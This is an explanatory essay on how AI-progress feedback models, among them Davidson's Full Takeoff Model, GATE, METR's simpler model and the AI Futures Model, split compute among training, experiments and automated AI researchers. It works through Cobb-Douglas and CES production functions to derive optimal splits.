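# How AI feedback models divide compute among training, experiments and automated researchers

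## The uses of compute and why the split matters

AI feedback models are mathematical forecasts of AI progress in which AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. Forecasters build them to estimate when AI could take over most research work and how fast progress would be afterwards. One of the earlier examples is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson (2023) presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Two later ones are *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027.

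All of these models include compute, the amount of calculation that AI chips can perform. Forecasters measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in H100 equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was standard in AI data centres in 2024. An AI company has a limited number of chips and several good uses for them, so anyone who models the company has to specify how it divides them.

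### The feedback loop

The loop begins with a training run, where the amount of compute and the quality of the algorithms determine how capable the model is. The company then uses copies of the model as researchers, who write code and plan experiments alongside the human staff. With enough chips to test their ideas, the people and AI systems find better algorithms. The next training run then produces a more capable model from the same chips, that model is a better researcher, and the cycle repeats. A weak form of this loop already exists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites AI companies that report that their own systems have sped up their research.

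Software efficiency and effective compute link one round of the feedback loop to the next. Software efficiency is how much capability the current algorithms extract from one unit of training compute, relative to a base year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson gives the example that one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^27 effective FLOP, because training an equally good model with 2020 algorithms would take ten times the compute. If a company then doubles its training compute while its researchers make the algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. In the feedback model, capability rises exactly as much as it would have with six times the training compute and unchanged algorithms.

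That last step is a strong simplification. It squeezes every kind of algorithmic progress into one number and leaves no room for a new method that does something the old ones could not do at any scale. Davidson also leaves data out of the inputs. (The vocabulary varies too. Tadepalli uses "effective compute" for the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply, which is a different quantity.)

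Capability affects the feedback loop through the automated fraction, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do in place of people. One of the simplest treatments is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In its model, the automated fraction follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. People move to the tasks that remain, so labour on each of those tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated fraction. Automating half the tasks doubles that labour, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. METR put the fraction at between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies 1.33 to 2 times as much labour on each remaining task.

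METR's formula works only if AI systems finish their tasks so quickly that nobody waits for them, which requires enough chips. Davidson therefore counts a task as one that AI could "readily automate" only when the AI is good enough to do it and there is enough compute to run all the copies needed. In Tadepalli's model, too, automating a larger fraction of tasks without raising efficiency only spreads the same chips over more tasks.

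### Four uses for one stock of chips

Training compute is used to train the next model meant for real use, including any later fine-tuning. Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast*, a background study for AI 2027, that OpenAI's main training effort in 2024 was equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for four months.

Experiment compute tests research ideas. In a typical small experiment, a team trains two small models, one with a single change to the algorithm, and keeps the change if that model does better. Other experiments are nearly as large as a final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) include among these the models that companies train but never release, and found that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending at the three companies they studied.

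Automation compute runs AI systems that do research work, such as a coding agent that fixes a bug for an engineer. Until recently, such work used little compute. Dean guessed that OpenAI used about 1,000 H100s for it in 2024, enough for roughly sixteen minutes of model output per employee per day.

Deployment compute runs models to answer customers' requests, such as translating a letter. Dean's estimate of deployment compute starts from a February 2024 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating 100 billion words a day.

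The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Companies use models to write synthetic data, which is text for training other models. The compute this takes fits best under training because the data goes into the next product, but Dean counts it separately, and Denain and Wu place it outside the final training run. Two published training shares can differ simply because they count synthetic data differently. Work on AI regulation divides compute another way. Both *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) split a company's compute among customers, safety research and work that advances capability. This split is useful for studying safety spending, but it combines training and experiments.

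However one categorizes the uses of compute, they compete for the same chips. While a chip is answering a customer's question, it can't train a model or run an experiment. But once researchers find a better algorithm, the company can use it on every chip and for every purpose at once. This is why experiments can be worth running even though they produce no model that anyone will use. Successful research improves every later training run, not just the one model that the same compute could have trained.

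Customers' payments do buy more chips, but chips take time to make and install, and a fast feedback loop might finish within months. For this reason, Tadepalli and most others who study a software intelligence explosion (accelerating AI progress driven by better software alone) assume a fixed stock of chips. Companies also can't always move chips freely between uses. Dean expects leading companies to run their AI researchers on chips specialised for running models, in which case they decide part of the split when they order the hardware.

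A company that put every chip into training would get a very large model built with last year's methods. One that put every chip into experiments would have excellent methods and no model. If it put them all into AI researchers, it would have a great many researchers and no compute for their experiments. Dean holds down the automation share in his forecast to avoid that outcome. The good splits lie between these extremes, and finding them requires a rule for how labour and experiments combine.

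### From labour and experiments to research output

Economists call such a rule a production function. It gives the amount of product for any combination of inputs. In a research production function, the inputs are experiment compute and research labour, meaning the thinking and coding done by people and AI systems. The product is research output, the rate at which useful improvements arrive.

The simplest version in common use is the Cobb-Douglas form:

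$$R = L^{\alpha} \times X^{1-\alpha}$$

Here R is research output, L is research labour and X is experiment compute. The exponent α is the labour weight, the share of research output that the modeller attributes to thinking and coding. If α is 0.3, doubling labour raises output by 23%, doubling experiment compute raises it by 62%, and doubling both doubles it. METR uses a labour weight between 0.12 and 0.35 and describes its parameters as educated guesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same formula for technology in general and suggests estimating the weight from labour's share of the economy. That is a reasonable starting point for research as a whole, but it is of little use for an AI company that spends far more on chips than a typical business does.

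Cobb-Douglas has a feature that some forecasters distrust. With experiment compute held fixed, enough labour can raise research output to any level whatever. The constant-elasticity form, or CES, lets the modeller remove that feature:

$$R = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) X^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The new substitution parameter, ρ (rho), measures how well extra labour makes up for scarce experiment compute. When ρ is above zero, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. Many economists instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ, as does *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). The two are related by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so the inputs are complements when σ is below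 one.

Researchers and the chips used for experiments are complements in an AI company, like bakers and an oven. In a bakery with one oven, a second baker helps a good deal because one can knead while the other minds the oven, but a tenth adds almost nothing because the dough is ready long before the oven is free. The disagreement is over how far extra researchers can make up for limited compute. Whitfill and Wu give the argument that more labour can stand in for more experiments through careful design and better choice of what to run. The opposing argument is that ideas eventually need a large and expensive test, however clever the researchers are.

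How much this matters depends on how lopsided the inputs become. Suppose that labour and experiment compute both start at 1, the labour weight is 0.3, and only labour then grows. Research output rises by these factors:

| Growth in labour | ρ = 0.5 (substitutes) | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | ρ = −0.15 (mild complements) | ρ = −0.5 (stronger complements) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
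| 100 times | 13.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 104 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Without limit | no ceiling | no ceiling | 10.8 | 2.04 |

METR defends Cobb-Douglas by arguing that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10 to 100 times over its forecast period. This defence holds up fairly well if ρ is about −0.15, which METR reports as the AI Futures Project's median. Cobb-Douglas then gives 8% more output than a model with that value of ρ at a tenfold change in the ratio, and 35% more at a hundredfold change. The defence is much weaker if ρ is −0.5. And once AI systems can do all research labour, the ratio could change by far more than a hundredfold, the range where the columns diverge.

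### Ideas get harder to find

The same research output yields smaller percentage gains in software efficiency as a field matures. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Most feedback models express these diminishing returns with a growth equation from the economics of innovation, dS/dt = R × S^(1−β), where R is research output, S is software efficiency, dS/dt is its rate of increase, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives a percentage growth rate of R/S^β. If β were zero, constant research output would improve software by the same percentage every year. Maintaining the percentage growth rate takes 41% more research output with each doubling of software efficiency if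 β is 0.5, and twice as much if β is 1. METR uses values of β from 0.3 to 1.

Some modellers add a second penalty, for work done in parallel. A thousand researchers working at once will repeat some of each other's work, so Tadepalli raises research output to a power of at most one before it enters the growth equation. *Agreements Have a Clock* applies a power of one half directly to research compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace.

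The loop speeds up if better software raises research output faster than β raises the difficulty of research, and the division of chips affects both. Training compute times software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines the fraction of tasks that are automated. Automation compute determines how much labour AI researchers supply, and experiment compute is a direct input to the production function. Moving a chip from experiments to training improves the next model but leaves the one after it worse than it might have been.

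### Four allocation rules

Modellers handle the split in different ways. Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, and he leaves the division among all the uses to future research. The AI Futures Project keeps the shares constant. Davidson lets the share of chips in the largest training run rise to a ceiling, after which training can grow only as fast as chip supply and software quality allow. Dean sets the shares by hand for each period to the end of 2027 and calls them a best guess. In *GATE*, a hypothetical planner chooses the split that maximizes the whole economy's long-run consumption.

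## The best split in a small worked model

The Cobb-Douglas and CES formulas are simple enough to solve by hand for the compute split that a well-run company would choose. This gives a useful comparison for the published models, most of which do not solve for the best split. The weights and growth rates below are illustrative and close to values that forecasters use, but the results are not estimates of what a real company should do.

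### The last chip-hour

A company has found the best split when the last chip-hour adds the same amount to progress in every use. If an extra chip-hour of running AI researchers would add more than an extra chip-hour of experiments, the company could make more progress by moving a chip-hour from experiments to researchers. Each move narrows the gap, because both uses have diminishing returns, until no further move helps. The exception is that a use should get nothing if its first chip-hour would add less than the last chip-hour elsewhere.

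Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put this rule in a form that makes the arithmetic short. They work with elasticities. The elasticity of research output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output rises when the company adds 1% more of that input. If a company minimises its costs, and doubling every input doubles output, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. An hour on a given chip costs the same whatever it does, so among uses of chips the rule becomes

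$$\frac{A}{X} = \frac{\varepsilon_A}{\varepsilon_X}$$

where A is automation compute, X is experiment compute, and the two epsilons are their elasticities. The reason is that one more chip-hour of automation adds ε_A × R/A to research output R, and one more chip-hour of experiments adds ε_X × R/X. Setting the two equal gives the formula. To find the best split, one only needs the elasticities.

Real companies may not find the best split. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if a company misjudges its options, you can still infer from its spending shares what its managers believe about the value of each input. They would like to use the shares this way but found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers.

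### When AI systems do all the research labour

The easiest case is the one where AI systems have taken over all the thinking and coding. If one chip can run n AI researchers, research labour is n × A, and the Cobb-Douglas formula becomes

$$R = (nA)^{\alpha} \times X^{1-\alpha}$$

with α as the labour weight. Here 1% more automation compute raises research output by α%, and 1% more experiment compute raises it by (1 − α)%. The elasticities are just the two weights, so A/X = α/(1 − α), and automation compute takes a share of research compute equal to the labour weight. With a weight of 0.25, the company spends 25% of its research compute on AI researchers and 75% on experiments. The range that METR uses for the weight would put the automation share between 12% and 35%.

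The best split does not depend on how many AI researchers the company can run per chip. If engineers make each researcher run on a tenth of the compute, the company can run ten times as many on the same chips and research output rises by 78%, but the best split stays the same. The best split also does not depend on the penalty for parallel work or the parameter for ideas getting harder to find. Both act on total research output, after the company has combined its inputs, so the split that gives the highest output before they apply also gives the highest output after.

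The post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a fully automated company with 10 million H100s that uses a fifth of its compute to run 10 million AI researchers. The formula gives the same share as this guess when the weight is 0.25, the company first sets aside 20% of its chips for training, and it has no customers to serve.

Cunningham and colleagues also use the automation share to gauge how strong the feedback loop is. They treat a more capable model as a substitute for more copies of a weaker one. From older estimates of that trade-off, they infer that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score over many benchmarks, is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies. More copies raise research output only in proportion to the automation share, so at a share of 25%, one extra point would raise output by roughly 4% to 8%. They calculate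 that output would have to rise by about 15% per point for progress to keep accelerating on its own. By this estimate, the loop falls short even when AI does all the labour. The estimate leaves out that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run each copy, which would strengthen the loop.

### When AI systems do part of it

Today people still do much of the research. Let f be the automated fraction and H the number of human researchers, and suppose that tasks combine with each other in the Cobb-Douglas way too. Each group spreads itself evenly over its own tasks, so research labour is

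$$L = \left(\frac{nA}{f}\right)^{f} \times \left(\frac{H}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

Adding 1% to automation compute now raises research labour by only f%, and research output by α × f%. The human researchers hold the remaining part of the labour weight, but they don't run on chips and so don't compete for them. The best automation share of research compute is

$$\frac{\alpha f}{\alpha f + (1-\alpha)}$$

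With a labour weight of 0.25 and an automated fraction of 0.4, the share is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.75), or about 12%. It is 3% at a fraction of 0.1, 23% at 0.9, and 25% at full automation, as in the simpler case. METR's range for January 2026 gives a share of 8% to 14%.

The best automation share rises roughly in proportion to the automated fraction while that fraction is small, and more slowly after that. A constant share can therefore be optimal at only one level of automation.

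Cunningham and colleagues note that in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. For the formula to give a rise that large, the automated fraction would have to go from under 1% to nearly everything in half a year, which is hard to believe. OpenAI had more likely been running far fewer AI researchers than was worthwhile and was catching up. If so, what companies did before 2026 is a poor guide to the best split.

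Tadepalli's task model helps to check two of the formula's assumptions. It also lets the company put its people and chips wherever they raise research output most, but only among research tasks, and it doesn't include experiments.

The first assumption is that there is enough AI labour to cover the tasks it can do. In Tadepalli's model, this fails when the automated fraction of tasks exceeds AI labour's share of total labour (AI plus human). AI labour is then spread so thinly across the automated tasks that human researchers do better by going back to help with them. Research labour becomes the sum of human and AI labour, and automating more tasks gains nothing. With an automated fraction of 0.4, the company needs AI labour worth at least two thirds of its human labour to avoid this. If AI labour were worth only a tenth of the total, an extra 1% of it would raise research labour by 0.1%,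 not 0.4%, and the 12% share would be too high.

The second assumption is that tasks combine as Cobb-Douglas. Tadepalli treats them as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in his calibration, so extra code does little to make up for a missing experiment plan. Suppose again that AI systems can do 40% of tasks, and that each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour as each human task. The elasticity of research labour with respect to AI labour falls from 0.4 to 0.13, because the human tasks are now the main limit on research, and the best automation share falls from 12% to about 4%.

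### When experiments hold researchers back

The same thing can happen between researchers and experiments. Go back to full automation, and replace Cobb-Douglas with the CES formula:

$$R = \left[\alpha (nA)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) X^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Setting the value of the last chip-hour equal in both uses now gives

$$\frac{A}{X} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)} \times n^{\rho/(1-\rho)}$$

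The best split now depends on the number of researchers per chip, whose exponent has the same sign as ρ. When ρ is negative, the company should spend a smaller share of its chips on researchers as each chip becomes able to run more of them. Similarly, if wages fell by 99% at the bakery with one oven, the owner would hire more bakers but put most of the savings into a second oven.

Suppose AI researchers become 100 times cheaper to run, and that the company starts with 25% of its research compute in automation. The result depends heavily on ρ:

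| ρ | Ratio of automation to experiment compute, compared with before | New automation share | Growth in number of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (substitutes) | 3.2 times | 51% | 205 times |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | unchanged | 25% | 100 times |
| −0.155 | 0.54 times | 15% | 61 times |
| −0.5 | 0.22 times | 7% | 27 times |
| −1 | 0.1 times | 3% | 13 times |

The AI Futures Project's median estimate of ρ is −0.155, but there is little evidence for any particular value. Even so, the company employs many more AI researchers than before in every row of the table. When ρ is negative, it uses only part of the saving for extra researchers and the rest for experiments. At a ρ of −0.2, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* puts the limit on progress from extra labour alone at about 30 times today's pace. A company close to that limit gains a good deal from another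 chip for experiments but almost nothing from another researcher.

The best split between AI researchers and experiments depends on how much compute a researcher needs relative to an experiment. If a better algorithm cut the compute needed for both by the same factor, the best split would not change. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, each experiment needs more compute while each researcher needs less, and the shift towards experiments is stronger than a count of AI researchers per chip would suggest.

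Automation and cheaper researchers therefore pull the automation share in opposite directions. More automated tasks raise it, and more labour per unit of experiment compute lowers it if ρ is negative. When both forces are present, with tasks combined as Cobb-Douglas and labour combined with experiments as CES, the ratio has a simple form:

$$\frac{A}{X} = f \times \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \left(\frac{L}{X}\right)^{\rho}$$

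The last factor compares research labour with experiment compute, measured so that it equals 1 at the start. An invented path from partial to full automation, with a labour weight of 0.25, gives these automation shares:

| Automated fraction | Labour relative to experiment compute | Share if ρ = 0 | Share if ρ = −0.155 | Share if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 23% | 17% | 9% |
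| 1 | 100 | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 25% | 10% | 1% |

With mild complements, the automation share rises while AI systems are taking over tasks, then falls once they have taken over every task. With stronger complements, it falls from the start. So a rule under which the share only rises needs ρ to be close to zero or positive, unless the modeller expects full automation to be far off.

Automated AI researchers may benefit from using extra compute to think more, not just to run more copies. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and run experiments, varied how much one model, Opus 5.0, could think while doing research. It ran the model at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, plus a version that had to keep working after launching an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. The score rose with the amount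 of thinking. Researchers who read the transcripts found that the version that had to keep working often wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Both habits get more out of each experiment, which is how labour can substitute for experiment compute. The test covers only one model and a limited range of effort, so it can't show whether the gains would continue at a hundred times the thinking.

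### Training against research

Training's share needs a different calculation, because research compute improves later software efficiency, while training compute contributes only to the model that the company eventually trains. The calculation therefore depends on the date by which the company wants that model.

Call that date the horizon, T years away. Let s be the share of compute that goes to training, held constant until then, with everything else going to research. Suppose software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the research share, and let g be the growth rate it would have if all compute went to research. By the horizon, software efficiency has multiplied by e^(g(1−s)T). Effective compute is then proportional to s × e^(g(1−s)T), and the company wants the largest value of its logarithm:

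$$\ln s + g(1-s)T$$

The first term is the benefit of a larger training share, and the second is the benefit of better software. Adding a little to s raises the first term by 1/s per unit and lowers the second by gT. The two balance at

$$s = \frac{1}{gT}$$

If that comes out above one, the horizon is too near for research to pay off, and the company should put everything into training.

METR assumes that software efficiency is currently growing fivefold a year. If a company got that rate with all its compute on research, g would be ln 5, or about 1.61. This is a cautious assumption, because real companies reach that rate with only part of their compute. The best training share is then 62% for a horizon of one year, 31% for two years and 21% for three. For any horizon under seven and a half months, the company should do no research.

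The advantage of doing research grows quickly with the time horizon. Compared with putting everything into training, the best split produces only 14% more effective compute over one year, but 2.9 times as much over two years and 9.5 times as much over three. The best split over three years puts almost four fifths of compute into research, but a company that expects to be overtaken within a year has little reason to do any.

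The result depends most on the assumption that growth is proportional to research compute. If doubling research compute less than doubles the pace of growth, the company should use a larger share of its compute for training. Under the square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock*, for example, the best training shares are 69%, 46% and 34% for one, two and three years. The best shares would also be higher if ideas get harder to find, because the second year of research would then produce less than the first.

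The quantity 1/g also appears in a calculation of how long a training run should last. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a researcher with a fixed budget who must finish a model by a deadline T. Starting later gives access to better hardware but leaves less time to train. If chips improve at a rate g, a run that starts at time S collects compute in proportion to e^(gS) × (T − S), which is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. At the 0.28 a year they estimated for hardware alone, the best run lasts 3.6 years. Adding the algorithmic progress measured at the time shortens it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later redid the calculation with algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware by 1.35 times a year, and got 8.6 months. It also found that the longest runs were lengthening by 1.4 times a year and would reach that limit around 2027.

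Those calculations assume that progress comes with time, whatever the researcher does, whereas a company splitting compute between training and research has to use chips to make progress. Both approaches still give the same amount of training. Using a share 1/(gT) of compute for training over T years is equivalent to using all the chips for 1/g years. At fivefold annual growth, that is seven and a half months of the company's entire compute, whether the horizon is one year or three.

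### The trouble with a single deadline

The formula s = 1/(gT) gives the optimal split only if the split is constant and all the training compute is counted as if it had used the software available at the horizon. But training done in the first month has to use the first month's methods. A company that wants the most effective compute on one known date would do better to put all its chips into research first and then all of them into training.

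Doing all the research before training produces much more effective compute than splitting the chips between them at a constant ratio. With a two-year horizon and fivefold annual growth again, a company that does only research for 16.5 months makes its software 9.2 times as efficient. If it then only trains for the remaining 7.5 months, it gets as much effective compute as all its chips would produce in 5.7 years with the original software. If the company instead keeps a constant split and trains each month with that month's methods, the best it can do is divide the chips roughly in half, which gives 2.5 years' worth. Training with all the chips from the first day gives two years' worth.

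No company behaves like this, and it would be foolish to. It would release no new model for more than a year, then stop all research for seven and a half months while it trained one. The model after that would start from methods seven and a half months old, with no newer research results to use. The plan is best only because nothing after the deadline has any value in the worked model. Moving the deadline doesn't help, since any date produces the same abrupt switch from research to training just before it.

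Sevilla and colleagues address a similar objection, that real researchers are often happy to wait a little longer for better results. They reply that many companies start their runs at different times, so in any quarter the company that releases the most compute-intensive model will be the one whose run came closest to the best length, whether or not it was aiming for a date. This is a fair defence of 1/g as the length of a run, but it helps less with the split. A company that trains one model while it researches the next has to divide its chips between the two at every moment, and the argument doesn't show how.

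Training has a second benefit that the formula leaves out. The company also uses the model it trains as a researcher, so a larger training run speeds up the research done on the other chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures on the trade-off between better models and more copies, and on how fast training compute raises capability. Together these imply, roughly, that 1% more training compute improves AI labour by as much as running 1% to 2% more copies. If the company's only aim is research output, AI systems do all the labour and the labour weight is 0.25, the best split is 20% to 33% for training, 17% to 20% for AI researchers and 50% to 60% for experiments. Training would then warrant a substantial share even in a company that never released a product. But this calculation assumes that a training run improves AI researchers immediately, whereas existing ones can start work today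 and better ones arrive only when the run is over.

Training can also reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes one way to do this, called overtraining, in which a company trains a smaller model on more data than the usual recipe calls for. The smaller model can match the quality of a larger one while using less compute for each word it produces. Some of the compute counted as training therefore makes automated research more efficient, so the two uses can't be neatly separated.

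### What an AI Futures Model author proposed

These difficulties came up in the comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's simpler model, asked why the forecasters made assumptions about how companies behave instead of assuming the best allocation. One of the model's authors, posting as bhalstead, answered that the team had given the question low priority because they thought it would affect the results less than other things. In the same reply, bhalstead admitted to getting confused about what "optimal" should mean and warned that solving for it could add variables to the model's differential equations. In bhalstead's example, a company that wants the most effective compute at the end of the year would do all its experiments first and then switch to training, and bhalstead wrote that a schedule of such deadlines "seems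 unnatural".

The same reply sketches a way around the deadline. Instead of asking what the chips are doing on a given day, count the training budget as an average over the year:

$$\text{training budget} = \text{all chips} \times \text{fraction in the largest training system} \times \text{fraction of the year that system is training}$$

A company that puts 60% of its chips into its largest training system, and uses it for one four-month run each year, uses 20% of its compute for training. For the other eight months those chips can run experiments. Assuming one large run a year, the modeller could look for the best combination of system size, run length and experiment compute. This removes the arbitrary date and fits how companies train large models, which is in bursts. But the author saw no easy solution. A run depends on software efficiency on the day it starts, which depends on how the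 company divided its chips months earlier, so the modeller has to solve for the whole path of choices at once.

*GATE* solves for a whole path over time. Its planner values consumption in every future year, so no single date dominates, and the amount of effective compute it gives to training determines how fast the largest training run grows. This approach requires much more computation and an assumption about the planner's objective.

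The AI Futures Model author also proposes a modest test that would take very little effort. It covers only the split of compute between AI researchers and experiments, leaving out training. It needs no deadline because both uses speed up software progress immediately. At each point in a forecast, the modeller would calculate how many extra experiment chips would exactly make up for losing one chip that runs AI researchers. If the split is the best one, the answer is always one. A higher number means the company is running too few AI researchers, and a lower number means too many.

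In the Cobb-Douglas example with a labour weight of 0.25, giving 12% of research compute to automation is the best split when AI systems can do 40% of tasks, and the test returns 1. If a company still gives 12% when AI systems can do every task, the test returns 2.5, so an extra automation chip is worth 2.5 extra experiment chips. The author expected the AI Futures Model to fail the test at least some of the time: "Theoretically this should always be 1. I bet it isn't though."

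## The Full Takeoff Model, with shares that rise to a ceiling

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model sets its compute shares by a schedule rather than optimizing them. The shares change slowly until AI becomes economically important, then climb quickly and stop at a ceiling. Davidson published the model in June 2023, and it appears to be the first full simulation of the feedback loop that includes a division of compute. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can adjust the inputs and see how the results change.

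Davidson wanted to estimate the length of the takeoff. It starts when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and ends when AI could automate every one, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The forecasts are now out of date, because they start from the chips, spending and algorithms of 2022, and AI has since advanced much faster than Davidson's best guess.

The model divides the world's compute, whereas the worked examples above divided one company's. A 10% share here means a tenth of what all the world's suitable chips can do in a year.

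### One step of the simulation

Each time step begins with the largest training run in the world. Its effective compute is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and the dollars spent on the run. In the best-guess version, a run equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and one equivalent to 10^36 FLOP produces AI that can do all of them. Davidson calls this 10,000-fold difference the effective FLOP gap, and fills in the other percentages by a rough extrapolation. Research tasks need somewhat smaller runs, so AI that could automate 20% of the economy's tasks might already have automated 40% of research tasks.

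The automated fraction then affects how much research gets done. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind Davidson's published summary, uses a simpler version of the earlier labour formula for the input to software research:

$$I = L^{1-f} \times C^{f}$$

Here L is the number of human researchers, f is the fraction of tasks automated, and C is automation compute multiplied by software efficiency. Doubling automation compute raises research input by 19% when a quarter of tasks are automated and by 68% when three quarters are. Davidson expects L to grow at about 25% a year and C at about 100%. At those rates, AI adds more to the growth of research input than people do once f passes a quarter.

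The full simulation uses the CES form, and Davidson's best guess for the substitution parameter between tasks is −0.5. Human work on the remaining tasks then limits what extra AI copies can do. Automating half the tasks doubles output, by the reasoning behind METR's formula, and unlimited copies of the AI would at most quadruple it again. At 20% automation, output rises by a total factor of between 1.25 and about 2, depending on how many copies are running. At 75%, the factor is between 4 and 64. The share of compute given to automated researchers therefore matters much more later in the simulation than early on, when even a large share makes little difference.

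Experiments in effect get a constant share of compute, because the model makes their input proportional to the physical compute available. In Davidson's equations for hardware research and for the wider economy, machines and equipment do a fixed fraction of tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. For software research, physical compute for experiments takes the place of the equipment. Davidson counts this compute in plain FLOP, without multiplying by software efficiency, so better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers but no more experiments. A shortage of experiments could then hold back software progress even after full automation.

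An outside reader of an earlier version had asked for something like this. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reader calls experiments a potentially important omission, but adds that small trials can often predict how a new design will behave at scale, so the compute a useful experiment needs might not grow along with the largest runs.

Each doubling of cumulative research input then produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Davidson started from image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, which implied 2.5 doublings. He halved this figure, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a well-defined test than on something nobody has built before. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later study of what follows full automation, gives a median of 1.2 for the same quantity.

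Hardware research works in much the same way, except that a new chip design helps only after factories have made the chips. The world's spending on compute also grows, partly because AI speeds up the economy. The model uses the new values in the next time step, where better software widens the range of tasks AI can do and increases the number of AI researchers on each one.

### The wake-up and the ceilings

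Davidson thinks companies, investors and governments underestimate what AI could be worth, and will "wake up" once its effects are obvious. In the best-guess version, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Investment roughly follows existing trends until then and grows much faster afterwards.

As of July 2022, the largest publicly known training run, for Google's PaLM model, had used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That was about 0.01% of the annual capacity of the world's discrete graphics chips, which an estimate commissioned by Davidson put at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Including ordinary processors, such as those in phones, makes the total ten times larger and the share ten times smaller. Davidson puts the realistic maximum share at about 10%. A developer could reach it by using 30% of the world's compute for four months, which averages to 10% over a year. The AI Futures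 Model author sketched the same kind of averaging.

The largest run's share could therefore grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Davidson expected spending on the largest run to grow faster than chip supply until 2030, raising that share about a hundredfold, and then to grow at the same rate as chip supply until the wake-up.

After the wake-up, the share grows about threefold a year until it reaches the ceiling. Davidson reasoned from 2012 to 2018, when the share of AI chips used in a training run grew tenfold about every 18 months. The guess for the future is slower, at tenfold in two years, because spreading one run across more chips would become a harder engineering problem. Davidson also found it conceivable that the share would grow a hundredfold in one year, or only tenfold in four.

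The *Takeoff speeds report* and the summary also both give a lower growth rate for the same quantity, 72% to 75% a year. Davidson uses continuous rates, so the share would only double each year. Starting from 1%, the largest run's share would reach 10% in about three years at this rate, compared with about two at the higher rate.

The share of compute that runs AI software researchers also rises quickly after the wake-up, to a ceiling of about 20% in the summary and about 10% in the *Takeoff speeds report*. The only argument for a ceiling this high is that demand for AI research will be strong and companies will use AI systems for it wherever these systems can help. Another share runs AI systems on hardware research, and the rest produces goods and services for everyone else.

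| Use of the world's compute | Before the wake-up | After the wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Rises until 2030, then steady | Grows two- to threefold a year | About 10% |
| AI software researchers | Small | Rises quickly | 10% to 20% |
| Software experiments | Constant | Constant | None |
| Goods and services | Remainder | Remainder | None |

A rising training share speeds up growth only until the share reaches its ceiling. Leaving out any help from AI, Davidson estimates that the effective compute of the largest run grows about fivefold a year just after the wake-up. Growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year once the share stops rising. If the share can still rise tenfold, that rise covers a quarter of a ten-thousandfold gap (counting in powers of ten), and crossing the whole gap takes about eight years. If the gap is a hundredfold, the same rise covers half of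 it, and crossing takes two to three years.

Davidson saw a danger in this because one large buyer could contract for most of a year's output from a leading chip company, make its largest run 100 times bigger, and cross most of a small gap at once. Scaling up earlier would leave no room for such a jump, but it might also bring the wake-up forward and leave less time to prepare.

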